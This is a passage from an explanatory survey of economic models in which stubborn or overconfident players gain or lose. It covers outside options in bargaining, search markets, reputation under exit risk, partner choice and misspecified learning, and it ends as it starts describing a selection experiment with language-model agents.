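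The 13 extortioners earned 27.1 cents per interaction, while the 16 players who had the same power but did not extort earned 22.1. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents, compared with 22.1 in the other groups, yet cooperated at least as often. A few partners resisted, and the extortioners usually replaced them soon afterwards. An inactive player earned nothing, so a partner who defected in protest could lose the next ten rounds' earnings as well as the small surplus from cooperating. In questionnaires after the game, many replaced partners said they regretted their early resistance.

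## What changes when the counterpart can leave or deal with others

In the experiment on replacing partners, the stubborn side could leave, and extortion flourished. Often the counterpart is the one who can leave. A buyer can try another shop, an employee can resign, and a business partner can find someone easier to work with. But in most of the models discussed so far, the counterpart can only hold out or give in.

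### When leaving beats giving in

In Abreu and Gul's bargaining contest, two evenly matched players each demand 0.6 of a sum, and each can get 0.4 by yielding. Flexible players imitate obstinate ones, and the resulting delay uses up a fifth of the sum. Compte and Jehiel's *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties* (2002) shows that an outside option can cancel this effect of obstinacy.

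Suppose either player can end the talks at any time, and both then get 0.45. A flexible player who is convinced that the other will never accept less than 0.6 gets more by leaving than by yielding, so nobody concedes to a demand of 0.6. A flexible player who demands 0.6 gets 0.45 when the other side leaves, whereas one who asks for about half gets 0.5 from any flexible opponent. Flexible players therefore have no reason to imitate obstinate ones, so a demand of 0.6 can come only from an obstinate player, and the best response is to leave at once. Compte and Jehiel proved that this equilibrium is unique, and that each flexible player in it reveals that it is flexible as soon as possible.

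The option raises each flexible player's expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.50, even though two flexible players never use it on each other. An obstinate player can expect only 0.45, so being obstinate is now worse than being flexible.

Compte and Jehiel reached a similar conclusion for options that arrive late or that only one side has. In the one-sided case, though, the side with the option can still gain by pretending to be obstinate. Suppose A can leave for 0.45 and B has no outside option. A will never yield to B, so B gains nothing by pretending. But B would rather take 0.4 than nothing, so A's pretense works. Atakan and Ekmekci (2009), in *Bargaining and Reputation in Search Markets*, proved that A then gets close to its full demand if offers follow each other quickly. The table shows what flexible players can expect when obstinate types are rare and equally common on both sides.

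| A's outside option | B's outside option | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Below 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | Below 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The option to leave protects a party from the other side's stubbornness and, if the other side cannot leave, lets that party benefit from being stubborn itself.

An outside option protects a bargainer only against demands that would leave them less than the option is worth. An option worth 0.45 does not help against a player who insists on 0.52, because yielding still brings 0.48. Fanning (2022), in *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture*, points out that Compte and Jehiel leave out such moderate types. Fanning's model has a seller, a buyer with an outside option, and commitment types that insist on many different prices. Flexible bargainers always imitate some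 of these types, however rare the types are.

Despite the imitation, the outcome is moderate. If the good is worth 1 to the buyer and the seller knows the value of the buyer's outside option, they agree at once on a price of about 0.5, or on 1 minus the option's value if that is lower. An option worth 0.45 leaves the price at about 0.5, and one worth 0.6 lowers it to 0.4. But if only the buyer knows the option's value, and it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the seller charges about 0.5, and half of the buyers leave although each could have gained from a lower price.

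### A laboratory test with robots

*The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) tested Compte and Jehiel's prediction with 392 students in Oslo and Copenhagen. Pairs took turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrank by 10% after each round. In some sessions, a quarter of each student's opponents were robots that always demanded 70%, and the students knew this. In some sessions, either player could end the talks, which left both with a third of the sum, slightly more than the 30% that the robots offered.

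With robots and no outside option, students opened with a demand of exactly 70% in 45% of cases. With the option, they did so in 13% of cases, and the average delay between two human players fell from 1.6 rounds to 0.3. Both results fit the theory.

Without robots, the option to leave had no effect on aggressive demands. Students asked for more than two thirds in 11% of openings when they could not leave and in 10% when they could. Heggedal and colleagues argue that imitating an obstinate player works only if people agree on what one looks like. A student can pass for obstinate by asking for 70% if both sides know that obstinate players ask for that much. But if one student associates obstinacy with 60% and another with 80%, a demand of 70% has no clear meaning, so there is little imitation for the option to leave to deter.

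Two further treatments support this explanation. In one, students played without robots and could demand only 50% or 70%, so there was only one obstinate demand to choose. Demands of 70% rose by 15 percentage points but stayed far below their level with robots. In the other, students learned after each game whether their opponent had been a robot, so nobody could pass for a robot once the game ended. Imitation hardly changed, which suggests that the robots mattered because everyone could learn from them what to imitate. However, Heggedal and colleagues did not measure beliefs directly.

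About one student in ten seems to have been obstinate without any incentive to be. These students kept asking for more than two thirds in later games, although their opponents almost always walked out.

The students also left too often. Many walked out on offers worth more than a third of the sum, and in the sessions with robots, the demands that made students leave at once averaged 65%. Leaving gave both sides the same amount, and some students evidently preferred a smaller equal payoff to a larger unequal one. The option to leave ended the long standoffs, but the broken deals lost about as much as the shorter bargaining saved. Pairs with the option lost 11% of the sum on average, within two percentage points of the loss without it.

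### When the next partner may be stubborn too

The experimenters set a fixed value for leaving. For most people who walk out of a negotiation, the outside option is another negotiation, with a partner who may also be stubborn.

Suppose that a share *s* of partners insist on 0.6 and the rest split equally. A player who would yield to the stubborn ones can expect 0.5 − 0.1*s* from a new match. If finding one takes time, so that a new match is worth *δ* times as much as one now, leaving a stubborn partner beats yielding when

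*δ*(0.5 − 0.1*s*) > 0.4.

| Worth of a new match relative to one now | Leaving beats yielding if the share of stubborn partners is |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | below 79% |
| 0.90 | below 56% |
| 0.85 | below 29% |
| 0.80 or less | never low enough |

With a discount factor of 0.75, for instance, even a guaranteed equal split with the next partner is worth only 0.375 now. The length of the search therefore matters at least as much as the number of stubborn partners.

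The calculation also assumes that flexible partners split equally. If they imitate stubborn ones instead, as in Abreu and Gul's contest, a new match is worth only 0.4 and leaving is worth 0.36 at *δ* = 0.9. Players then yield rather than leave, which makes imitation worthwhile. Either pattern seems able to sustain itself, because when nobody imitates, players would rather leave than yield, and imitation gains nothing.

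The published version of Atakan and Ekmekci's paper on search markets (2014) shows that the favorable pattern is the fragile one. In their model, firms and workers enter a market, meet at random, and bargain, then either make a deal or go back to searching. Some firms and some workers are stubborn.

The proof in the 2009 version counts arrivals. Suppose 100 firms and 100 workers arrive every week, including two stubborn firms and one stubborn worker. If flexible players dealt only with each other, 98 flexible firms would arrive for 99 flexible workers. One worker a week would be left over, and none would give up, since searching would still be worth more than quitting. The backlog would grow forever, so this pattern cannot be a steady state. Atakan and Ekmekci rule out the remaining possibilities in a similar way and conclude that, in any steady state, leaving is worth no more to either side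 than yielding to a stubborn partner.

With demands of 0.6 and *δ* = 0.9, entering the market is then worth at most 0.44 to either side, less than the 0.5 from an immediate equal split. This limit depends on what stubborn types demand, not how common they are, so it holds even if they are one arrival in a million. An efficient outcome is possible only if stubborn types are exactly as common among arriving firms as among arriving workers, and even then inefficient outcomes are also possible. In the outcome that Atakan and Ekmekci construct, flexible players hold out against each other and some negotiations break down, so access to the market increases the waste from stubbornness.

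When one side of the market outnumbers the other, members of the larger side lose their outside option. If 110 workers arrive each week for 100 firms, some workers must give up without a job, and they will do so only if staying in the market is worth almost nothing. Workers therefore accept a stubborn firm's terms, but firms never yield because they can easily find another worker. Only firms gain by imitating stubborn types, and they imitate the greediest type of firm. If some firms insist on a share of 0.6 and others on 0.8, flexible firms get close to 0.8. Without any stubborn types, equally patient firms and workers would split each deal about evenly, despite the queue of workers.

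Compte and Jehiel's result is therefore most convincing when a party's alternative doesn't depend on another bargain, as when a buyer can go to a shop with posted prices or make a part in-house. It is least convincing when the only alternative is a long search among similar negotiators.

### Who needs whom

The possibility of exit gives competitors another reason to be stubborn, because a stubborn firm can drive its rival out and earn more once the rival is gone. Suppose the rival in the two-firm market could earn 10 a year in another business. It would stay if the other firm were flexible, because it would earn 16, but leave if the other firm were fixed at 6 units, because it would earn only 9. The fixed firm's profit would then double from 18 to 36. An overconfident firm that overestimates by 3 would do nearly as well, earning 33.75.

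In bargaining or joint work, a stubborn player whose partner leaves gets nothing from that partner. If it has only one chance to deal and a share *y* of partners yield to its demand of 0.6, it gets 0.6*y* on average. It does better than a flexible player, who gets 0.5, only if more than five partners in six yield.

But a stubborn player may be able to search too. If it can keep looking, and each new match is worth 0.9 of one now, it can expect

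0.6*y* / (0.1 + 0.9*y*),

which exceeds 0.5 as soon as more than a third of partners yield. Easy search thus helps both sides. It lets flexible players avoid a stubborn one, and it lets the stubborn one look for somebody who cannot afford to leave, such as a supplier with no other customers. A disposition that fails with most partners can still pay.

The stubborn side may also threaten to leave. *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* (Ozyurt, 2015) models bargaining in which some obstinate types refuse to lower their demand and leave if it isn't met by a deadline. Flexible negotiators can imitate them. If one player can set such a deadline, the deal becomes unique and efficient, and bargaining power shifts.

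### Exit that ends the game

The stubborn player may be the one that disappears, since a firm can go bankrupt while it is still proving that it will not back down. If rivals might doubt the firm for six years, and it had a 50% risk of bankruptcy in each, its chance of surviving all six would be 1 in 64.

*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* examines how much of the reputation argument holds when the players' actions affect how likely the game is to end. A long-run player faces a new short-run opponent in each round and earns nothing after the game ends. It doesn't discount the future, so only the risk of exit makes later rounds worth less. The main negative result is that a reputation can be nearly worthless even to such a patient player. For some survival probabilities, there are equilibria in which the player gets almost nothing, although a public commitment would bring it an arbitrarily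 large payoff.

In these equilibria, later opponents reward the player for revealing at the start that it is flexible, but revealing this will very probably end the game before any reward arrives.

Two conditions together restore the commitment payoff. First, the long-run player must value future payoffs enough, after allowing for the risk of exit, to prefer keeping the commitment over taking the immediate gain from abandoning it. Second, opponents must act the same way whenever they hold the same belief about the player's type. Under this second condition, once everyone knows that the player is flexible, opponents treat it from then on as they would in a single encounter, so revealing flexibility no longer brings a reward. When both conditions hold, the long-run player makes the commitment move in every round.

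The danger of exit can strengthen a chain store's reputation for fighting entrants if sharing the market is even more dangerous than fighting. Suppose the chain earns 2 in a year without entry, 1 if it shares the market with an entrant, and 0 if it fights. It survives 99% of the years without entry, half of the years in which it fights, and a tenth of the years in which it shares. A chain that always deters entry earns 198 in total over its expected lifetime, while one that always shares earns about 0.11. Fighting brings in no profit that year, but it leaves the chain a half chance of earning 198. Under these assumptions, the chain would fight any entrant, so nobody enters.

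Whether entrants meet the second condition is an empirical question. The condition seems reasonable for strangers who arrive one at a time and want only to know what kind of chain they face, but less obviously so for opponents who can coordinate on the details of a long record.

A second application concerns a government that wants a reputation for punishing failed revolts. A successful revolt is worth 1 to each rebel, and a failed one costs each rebel *c*. When the government's strength varies little and everyone can judge it closely, a reputation for punishment works only if the government can on average withstand an attack by more than 1/(1 + *c*) of the population, which is a quarter if *c* is 3. A government below this threshold almost surely falls in the first round, before a reputation can help it.

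### One reputation, several negotiations

The chain store gained by carrying one reputation from town to town, but each local competitor played only one round, and nobody suspected the competitors of being obstinate. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) studies a central player who negotiates with two lasting opponents at once, when any of the three may be obstinate. Everyone sees every concession. The central player is either obstinate in both negotiations or flexible in both, so giving in to one opponent reveals that it will give in to the other.

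In a model where a central player bargains with two opponents, the central player never does better than it would in two separate negotiations, and sometimes does worse. In one example, all three players demand 60% of the sum in each deal and discount the future at 1% a day. Each player's reputation is the probability that others assign to it being obstinate, which is 0.02 for the central player, 0.08 for the stronger opponent and 0.01 for the weaker one.

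If the negotiations were separate, the weaker opponent would give in to the central player immediately half the time. The central player would give in immediately to the stronger opponent three quarters of the time. In both negotiations, any player still holding out would then give in at a rate of 2% a day.

When the negotiations are public, the stronger opponent can begin by waiting. The central player now loses more by giving in, because it gives up both deals at once. To keep it from quitting, the weaker opponent has to give in at 4% a day. The weaker opponent's reputation therefore grows at 4% a day and reaches the stronger opponent's 0.08 after 52 days. The central player's reputation grows at only 2% a day and would need 69 days. In equilibrium, both must get there on the same day, so in this example the central player has to give in at the start 29% of the time to close the gap.

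| Player | Reputation | Expected payoff, separate negotiations | Expected payoff, public negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central player (two deals) | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Stronger opponent | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Weaker opponent | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The central player loses its whole advantage over the weaker opponent, who gains from the quarrel between the other two and gains more when more depends on it. If the deal with the stronger opponent is three times as large, the central player gives in at the start 58% of the time and the weaker opponent expects a payoff of 0.52. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser suggest that this is why small holdout creditors can get unusually good terms from a government in default, and small unions from a firm that is also bargaining with a large union.

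Who is affected by publicity depends on how the three players' reputations for obstinacy rank. If the central player is at least as likely to be obstinate as either opponent, publicity changes nothing. If it ranks between them, it loses, and the loss doesn't disappear as obstinate types become rare, provided that the ratios between the three reputations stay fixed. If it is the least likely of the three to be obstinate, its total stays the same, but the stronger opponent loses and the weaker one gains.

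Negotiating with one opponent after the other can hurt the central player even when all three reputations are equal. The same is true if the second opponent sees only that the first negotiation has ended and not who gave in, because any settlement makes the central player seem more likely to be flexible. The model includes no outside options, so these results might change if an opponent could also leave.

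### Choosing partners by disposition

In the evolutionary models discussed so far, partners meet at random, and a visible disposition benefits its holder because the partner sees it and adjusts. If people can see dispositions before they choose a partner, they can also avoid anyone whose disposition they dislike.

Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, study a large population whose members pair up, agree on how to play a game, and leave their partners whenever two of them would both prefer to be together. In one example, some players always take the same action and others care only about their own payoff. A fixed-action player gets 4 if its partner gives way, and the partner gets 2. Two selfish players can take turns giving way and average 3 each. If pairing were random, fixed-action players would have the usual commitment advantage while they were rare, because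 they would earn 4 against selfish players, who earn 3 with each other. But two selfish players with fixed-action partners would both do better together, so they leave. The fixed-action players then have to pair with each other, and each gets less than 2.

Selfishness does not always win under partner choice either. Selfish players cannot always keep an agreement that would be best for both, because each may be tempted to break it. Players who care only about the total payoff can keep such agreements, but they may accept a bad share of the total, and other types can exploit them.

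Wang and Wu identify two kinds of preference that avoid both problems. Players with the first kind seek the largest joint payoff and, among the outcomes that achieve it, prefer the one that is best for themselves. Players with the second kind value only matches with their own type and, within those, the joint payoff. When everyone can see everyone's type, players with either preference earn on average at least as much as any competing type, whatever each type's share of the population. They can also resist exploitation by leaving, because a player who gets less than half of the largest joint payoff can find another of the same type in the same position and agree to share equally.

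When types are hidden, only the preference for one's own kind keeps this guarantee. A player of the first kind may stay in a bad match because a new partner could be of another type and not play as agreed. A player who values only its own kind gets nothing it cares about from an outsider, so the risk of meeting another outsider does not deter it from leaving. Such a player resembles the newcomers with a secret handshake, except that it tries to avoid outsiders and the newcomers had to keep playing with them.

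Commitment still matters when counterparts can choose their partners, but a different kind succeeds. A binding disposition attracts partners if it assures them of at least as much as they could get elsewhere, while a disposition to insist on 0.6 drives them away. Wang and Wu connect their results to Frank's model of people who prosper because they cannot lie well.

Wang and Wu assume that finding a new partner takes no time and costs nothing. Under that assumption, a new match in the bargaining example would be worth as much as the present one, and leaving a stubborn partner would be better than yielding as long as any flexible partners remained. If a new match were worth only 0.75 times as much as the present one, partners would see the stubbornness just as clearly but still accept 0.4.

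## Whether overconfident beliefs last when results contradict them

An overconfident belief makes predictions that results can contradict, whereas a bargainer's demand for 0.6 of every sum predicts nothing, so the bargainer can keep making it whatever happens. In the two-firm market, one firm believes the price is 15 minus total output, so it makes 6 units and expects a price of 6. The price is actually 12 minus total output, so the firm gets a price of 3 that year and again the next. It keeps its commitment advantage only if it ignores the gap between the expected and actual prices or explains it in a way that leaves its output unchanged.

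### Explaining a price of 3

Suppose the firm changes one of its beliefs until the price it expects matches the price it gets. The rival has accurate beliefs throughout and best-responds to the firm's output.

| How the firm explains the low price | Its output in the end | Price | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck, every year | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Demand is weaker than it thought | 4 | 4 | 16 |
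| The rival secretly sells more than it admits | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Each extra unit lowers the price by more than it thought | 3.2 | 4.4 | 14.0 |

Only the first explanation preserves the advantage, and it soon becomes hard to believe. If luck typically moves the price by about 1 (a standard deviation of 1), a shortfall of 3 or more should happen about once in 740 years.

The other rows follow from a simple rule. A profit-maximizing firm sets its output equal to the price divided by how much it thinks one more unit of its own would lower the price. If it knows that this amount is 1 and has learned to expect the right price, it makes 4 units like any accurate firm, whether it blames weak demand or a dishonest rival. The firm in the last row is still too optimistic about demand. It believes that the price starts from 15, so it has to conclude that each unit lowers the price by about 1.4, and it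 makes fewer units than an accurate firm.

### Traders and their managers

The best-known economic argument for overconfidence assumes that beliefs stay fixed, so this problem doesn't arise. In *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, Kyle and Wang (1997) modeled two traders with private information about an asset and showed that an overconfident trader can earn more than a rational opponent, and more than he would earn if he were rational. The reason is the same as in the two-firm market, with aggressive trading in place of high output. For some parameter values, two funds choosing their managers face a prisoner's dilemma in which both hire overconfident ones.

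The "agreement to disagree" in the title means that the traders know they hold different beliefs and neither persuades the other. A manager who compared his forecasts with later prices could learn how good his information was, and his advantage would shrink as he learned. But the fund has no reason to correct him, and it can keep him for his good results even if it knows he is overconfident. Rousseau, Germain and Vanhems obtained the same results as Kyle and Wang when the market makers who set prices are rational, but different results when the market makers are irrational too.

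### Claiming what a stronger rival might leave

In *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, Johnson and Fowler (2011) make a case for overconfidence that does not depend on rivals responding to it. In their model, two individuals can each claim a resource worth *r*. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses *c*, and the stronger one takes the resource. Each individual claims the resource when it thinks it is stronger than its rival. It misjudges its rival's strength by *ε*, upwards or downwards with equal probability, and may also overrate or underrate its own.

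When *r*/*c* is above 3/2, the only stable population consists of individuals who all overrate themselves by exactly *ε*. This bias cancels the worst error they can make about a rival, so they never pass up a resource they would win in a fight, but they sometimes claim one against a stronger rival and lose.

The threshold of 3/2 comes from comparing what an unbiased newcomer to the overconfident population saves with what it gives up, assuming errors are small. The newcomer stays out of some fights it would have lost, which saves *c* each time. It also passes up about as many resources it would have won, each worth *r* − *c*/2 on average because the weaker rival contests only half of them. Overconfidence is stable if *r* − *c*/2 is greater than *c*, or equivalently if *r* is greater than 1.5*c*. If *r* is 100 and *c* is 50, the newcomer saves 50 for each losing fight it avoids and gives up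 an average of 75 for each resource it passes up.

When *r*/*c* is between 1/3 and 3/2, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals is stable, and so is an unbiased population if errors are small enough. Below 1/3, underconfidence can take over. In Johnson and Fowler's simulations with errors of varying size, overconfidence prevailed whenever *r*/*c* was above about 0.7, or above 0.45 if a fight harmed the winner only a fifth as much as the loser. Greater uncertainty about rivals led to a larger bias.

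Individuals in this model cannot see one another's confidence, so nobody backs down because a rival is overconfident, and the gain from overconfidence is not a commitment advantage. Both sides enter each fight believing they are the stronger, so one of them is always wrong, but the loser does not revise its opinion of itself.

If individuals did learn from results, they probably wouldn't need the false belief. An individual who judged its own strength correctly, and claimed unless the rival seemed stronger by more than *ε*, would make the same claims and earn the same. Overconfidence helps here because it corrects for a crude rule of claiming only when one seems stronger than the rival. Johnson and Fowler argue that evolution may have favored the bias as a shortcut that takes less thought than weighing possible gains against possible losses.

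### A mistake that fits the data

Overconfidence can work as a commitment only if the belief survives the holder's own results. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies when this can happen. Each player has a model, which is the set of beliefs they consider possible. They adopt the belief in this set that best fits their data, then choose the action that seems best under it. Models spread according to their holders' real payoffs. A misspecified model excludes the truth, so its holder can't learn the truth from any amount of data.

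The main illustration is a market with two firms. Each firm is certain how much one more unit of output lowers the price, and it uses past prices to estimate the intercept (the price at zero output). In the example here, each additional unit actually lowers the price by 1, and the intercept is 12. The table shows what happens to a rare firm that is wrong about the effect of output on price in a market of accurate firms that recognize it.

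| Believed fall in price per unit | Intercept it infers | Output | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15.75 | 3 | 13.50 |
| 1 (correct) | 12 | 4 | 16.00 |
| 0.9 | 11.19 | 4.29 | 16.53 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 18.00 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 8 | 16.00 |

The firm that believes the price falls by 0.5 per unit reaches its Stackelberg payoff and never sees data that contradict its belief. It makes 6 units, its rival makes 3, and it expects a price of 7.5 − 0.5 × 9 = 3. Although it is wrong about demand, it correctly predicts the overall effect of making more, because an accurate rival cuts back by half a unit for each unit the firm adds, so the price falls by only 0.5. By contrast, the firms with the highest estimates of the intercept earn the least.

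The mistake about the slope also lasts when it becomes common. Firms that make it and mostly meet others like themselves infer an intercept of 7.2. They produce and earn the same amounts as firms in the population where every firm overestimates the intercept by 2.4, and accurate newcomers again earn less. But they correctly expect the price of 2.4, whereas the firms that overestimate the intercept expected 4.8.

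The firm keeps its advantage only if it cannot consider the true slope. If it allowed for a range of slopes that included the correct one, it could learn both numbers and would then earn 16 like everyone else. Work by He and Libgober shows that simply adding possibilities to the correct model cannot guarantee an advantage over it, so the mistaken model has to leave out something true. Rivals must also be able to tell who holds the mistaken model, since in a single game with hidden types an accurate player never does worse than a mistaken one.

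### The illusion of control

He and Libgober also construct a mistaken model whose holder does as well as possible against accurate opponents. The holder has an illusion of control, believing that its results depend only on its own action. In the two-firm market, a firm with this model believes that the price is 6 minus half its own output, whatever its rival makes. This is the price when an accurate rival best-responds, so the firm makes 6 units and gets the price of 3 that it expected. But when two such firms meet, both make 6 units and the price is zero.

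A player who faces several kinds of game needs a different commitment in each. If the intercept doubled to 24, a firm fixed at 6 units would earn 54, less than the 64 that accurate firms earn. The firm that believes the fall is 0.5 would learn from prices that demand had grown, make 12 units and earn 72. Learning is useful here but not essential, since a firm that always made twice as much as its rival would get the same result.

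In other settings, no fixed belief is good enough. He and Libgober give an example with two equally likely games, A and B, in which players choose among three actions and either succeed or fail. The accurate residents succeed 30% of the time in A and 40% in B. A player with a fixed belief has trouble telling the games apart, because an accurate opponent may choose the third action in either. The table shows the best result such a player can guarantee with each response to that action.

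| Player | Success in game A | Success in game B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate residents | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| Fixed belief, responds with the first action | at most 10% | at most 55% | at most 32.5% |
| Fixed belief, responds with the second action | at most 30% | at most 14% | at most 22% |
| Fixed belief, responds with the third action | at most 20% | at most 40% | at most 30% |
| Illusion of control, learns which game it is in | 30% | 50% | 40% |

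The learner considers two beliefs, one suited to each game, and under both, only its own action matters. Suppose it holds the B belief in game A. It chooses the first action and expects to succeed half the time, but it succeeds only a tenth of the time. The A belief, which is also false but more profitable, predicts exactly that success rate, so the learner switches to it and chooses the second action from then on.

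He and Libgober prove more generally that some mistaken model can displace the correct one if accurate players fall short of their Stackelberg payoff in at least one game and players can tell the games apart by their results. If, in addition, no fixed belief or mixture of fixed beliefs gives players at least the payoff of accurate players in every game, then for some mix of games only a mistaken model that still lets players learn can displace the correct one. No mistaken model can displace the correct one where payoffs don't depend on anyone else's actions.

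Learning can also change whether a bias helps or hurts a firm. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (He and Libgober, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, considers firms that receive private signals about demand. A firm that overestimates how similar its rival's signals are to its own expects the rival to produce a lot whenever its own signal is good. If the firm cannot learn about prices, it produces less in response and does worse than accurate rivals. If it can learn, it notices that the price falls less than it expected and concludes that output hardly affects the price. It then produces more, and the same bias becomes an advantage.

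### Losing when rare and winning when common

A mistaken belief can also depend on whom its holder usually meets. In an investment game that He and Libgober use to illustrate this, two players each invest 1 or 2. Productivity is the sum of their investments, apart from some noise, and each player receives their own investment times productivity, minus 5.5 if they invested 2. Two players who invest 1 get 2 each, and two who invest 2 get 2.5 each. If they differ, the one who invests 1 gets 3 and the other gets 0.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so players with accurate beliefs always invest 1.

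Mistaken players think that productivity is some multiple of the sum of the two players' investments, minus 6, and they estimate the multiple from their results. When mistaken players are rare, they nearly always meet accurate players. The mistaken players invest 2, see a productivity of 3, and infer a multiple of 3. They therefore expect that investing 1 would reduce productivity to zero, so they keep investing 2 and earn 0.5. Accurate players earn 2 from one another and 3 from the mistaken ones.

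When mistaken players are common, they mostly invest 2 with each other, see a productivity of 4, and infer a multiple of 2.5. With this lower estimate, they think investing 2 alongside someone who invests 1 is a bad idea, so they invest 2 with their own kind and 1 with accurate players. They now earn 2.5 from each other, while an accurate player earns 2 from everyone. If the noise is normally distributed, they can sustain this belief once they make up about 43% of the population.

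This could not happen with two fixed dispositions, because a fixed disposition behaves the same way toward a given opponent no matter how common the disposition is. Small-scale tests of players who learn can therefore be misleading. A mistake might persist if it somehow became common, even if players who make it lose every trial against accurate players.

### Learning that makes things worse

Feedback can also leave an overconfident person worse off than if they had learned nothing. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) models a person who is certain of an inflated view of their ability and learns about something else that affects their results, such as the quality of their team.

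For example, suppose a leader's output is his ability plus his team's quality, minus half the gap between the responsibility he gives the team and its quality. His ability is 50, but he believes it is 60. The team's quality is 100, and he starts by giving it a responsibility of 100, so there is no gap. He expects an output of 160 and gets 150. He blames the team and decides that its quality is only about 93.

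The damage grows because he can change how much he delegates. He takes responsibility away from the team, which lowers output to about 147, so he concludes that the team is even worse, at about 89. If each round lasts long enough for luck to average out, and he judges the team by the latest round, his estimate falls to 80 and output to 140. Output then matches what he expects (60 + 80), so his results no longer give him a reason to doubt himself.

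A larger penalty for delegating badly increases an overconfident leader's final error, because he blames the team for losses he caused. Underconfidence does much less harm. An underconfident leader at first overrates the team, but the losses from delegating too much lower his opinion of it, which brings him closer to the truth.

| Output lost per unit of wrong delegation | Overconfident by 10: error about the team | Output lost | Underconfident by 10: error about the team | Output lost |
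|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

In some cases overconfidence does no lasting harm. If output depends only on effort and the total ability of leader and team, the leader underrates the team by as much as he overrates himself, so he gets the total right and chooses the right effort. Similarly, the firm that suspects its rival of secret sales ends up producing the same 4 units as a firm with accurate beliefs.

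Heidhues and colleagues also consider what happens when the person can leave. An overconfident person may enter a task too readily and persist too long at first, but he can later quit too easily because he has grown pessimistic about his surroundings. He may leave a good team and then do the same with the next, contrary to the usual picture of an overconfident partner as someone who never gives up.

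Overconfidence can persist even when it is harmful. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) finds that when people can switch from their view of the world to a competing one, overconfidence is more likely to survive than underconfidence, because it creates a false belief about the surroundings that reinforces itself. The fact that overconfidence is common is therefore weak evidence that it is beneficial.

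### Two learners at once

The leader's team did not learn or adjust. *A Multi-Agent Model of Misspecified Learning with Overconfidence* (Ba and Gindin, 2021) models two overconfident people learning about the same thing. In one example, two engineers work on a joint project. Both overrate their own skill, so the results disappoint them and they underrate the project. If a weak project seems to need more effort, each works harder. The extra effort raises expected output more than actual output, so both become more pessimistic and work harder again. In other settings, the two learning processes dampen each other.

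Both engineers can end up better off than if they had judged themselves correctly. People who share the benefits of a project tend to do too little, because each ignores what the other gains, and modest overconfidence can offset this. The gain depends on the engineers overestimating themselves rather than underestimating themselves. Overconfident firms in the two-firm market also produce more than accurate ones, but each firm's extra output hurts the other.

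Optimism may also help only the opponent. In *Higher-Order Misspecification and Equilibrium Stability* (Murooka and Yamamoto, 2023), two producers harm a shared environment, and one of them overestimates how good the environment would be without their production. When conditions turn out worse than she expected, she concludes that production does more damage than it does. In one version of the example, each unit of production does 0.8 of damage to each producer, and both should make 0.2 units. If the optimist overestimates the environment by 0.0175, she estimates the damage at 0.85 and makes 0.15 units. She loses 0.00125, and the other producer gains 0.04, or 32 times as much.

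That calculation assumes each producer knows what the other believes. If neither realizes that they disagree, even the slightest optimism almost surely drives their beliefs to opposite extremes. Suppose one producer becomes a little more worried about damage and cuts production. She assumes the other has done the same, but he has increased his. Conditions are then worse than she expected, so she becomes more worried. He makes the opposite mistake and becomes less worried. In the example, one ends up certain that the damage is 0.9 and makes 0.1 units, while the other is certain that it is 0.7 and makes 0.3.

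The player who makes 0.3 gains at the other's expense, but either player can end up in that position, so optimism doesn't reliably lead to it. Murooka and Yamamoto expect the same instability in some team projects and in competition between firms. Overconfidence therefore seems to give a commitment advantage only if opponents know about the belief or at least observe what the overconfident player does.

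### How the surviving mistake could still fail

Overconfidence keeps its strategic value best when it is an error about the effects of one's own actions. A firm can keep underestimating how much its output lowers the price, because it can adjust its other beliefs to fit the results without becoming less aggressive. But if the firm is too optimistic about demand, that optimism disappears, stops affecting its behavior, or makes it too cautious once it tries to account for its disappointing results.

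Even the firm that believes each extra unit lowers the price by 0.5 could discover its error by experiment. If it cut its output from 6 to 5 while its rival stayed at 3, it would expect the price to rise to 3.5 but would see 4. The experiment works only if the rival's output stays the same. If the rival quickly raised its output to 3.5, the price would rise only to 3.5, and a firm that looked only at its own output and the price would take this as proof that it had been right.

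A patient rival is a greater threat. If the rival keeps making 4 units against a firm fixed at 6, it earns 8 every year instead of 9. Against the firm that believes each extra unit lowers the price by only 0.5, it also earns 8 at first. But that firm expects a price of 2.5, gets 2, and decides that demand is weaker than it thought. It gradually cuts its output to 5.33 units, and the rival then earns 10.67. If the rival commits to 6 units instead, the firm eventually cuts its output to 4, and the rival earns 12 to the firm's 8. A firm with accurate beliefs facing the same rival would make 3 units and earn 9.

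## Selection experiments with AI agents

Researchers can use the evolutionary models to calculate which types would spread, but with AI agents they can run the selection process itself. They let agents earn money, remove those that fail, copy those that succeed, and read the survivors' instructions to see how they have changed.

The clearest example is *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, in which Pilgrim and colleagues gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Each agent began with a balance of 1,000 and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters chose one of the five most profitable agents at random, had the model write a variation of that agent's prompt,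 and replaced the bankrupt agent with one using the new prompt.

One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged 1 for each token, the short piece of text providers use to measure a model's output. The agents did not know the payment rule and got no feedback. These averages are from ten runs of each market.

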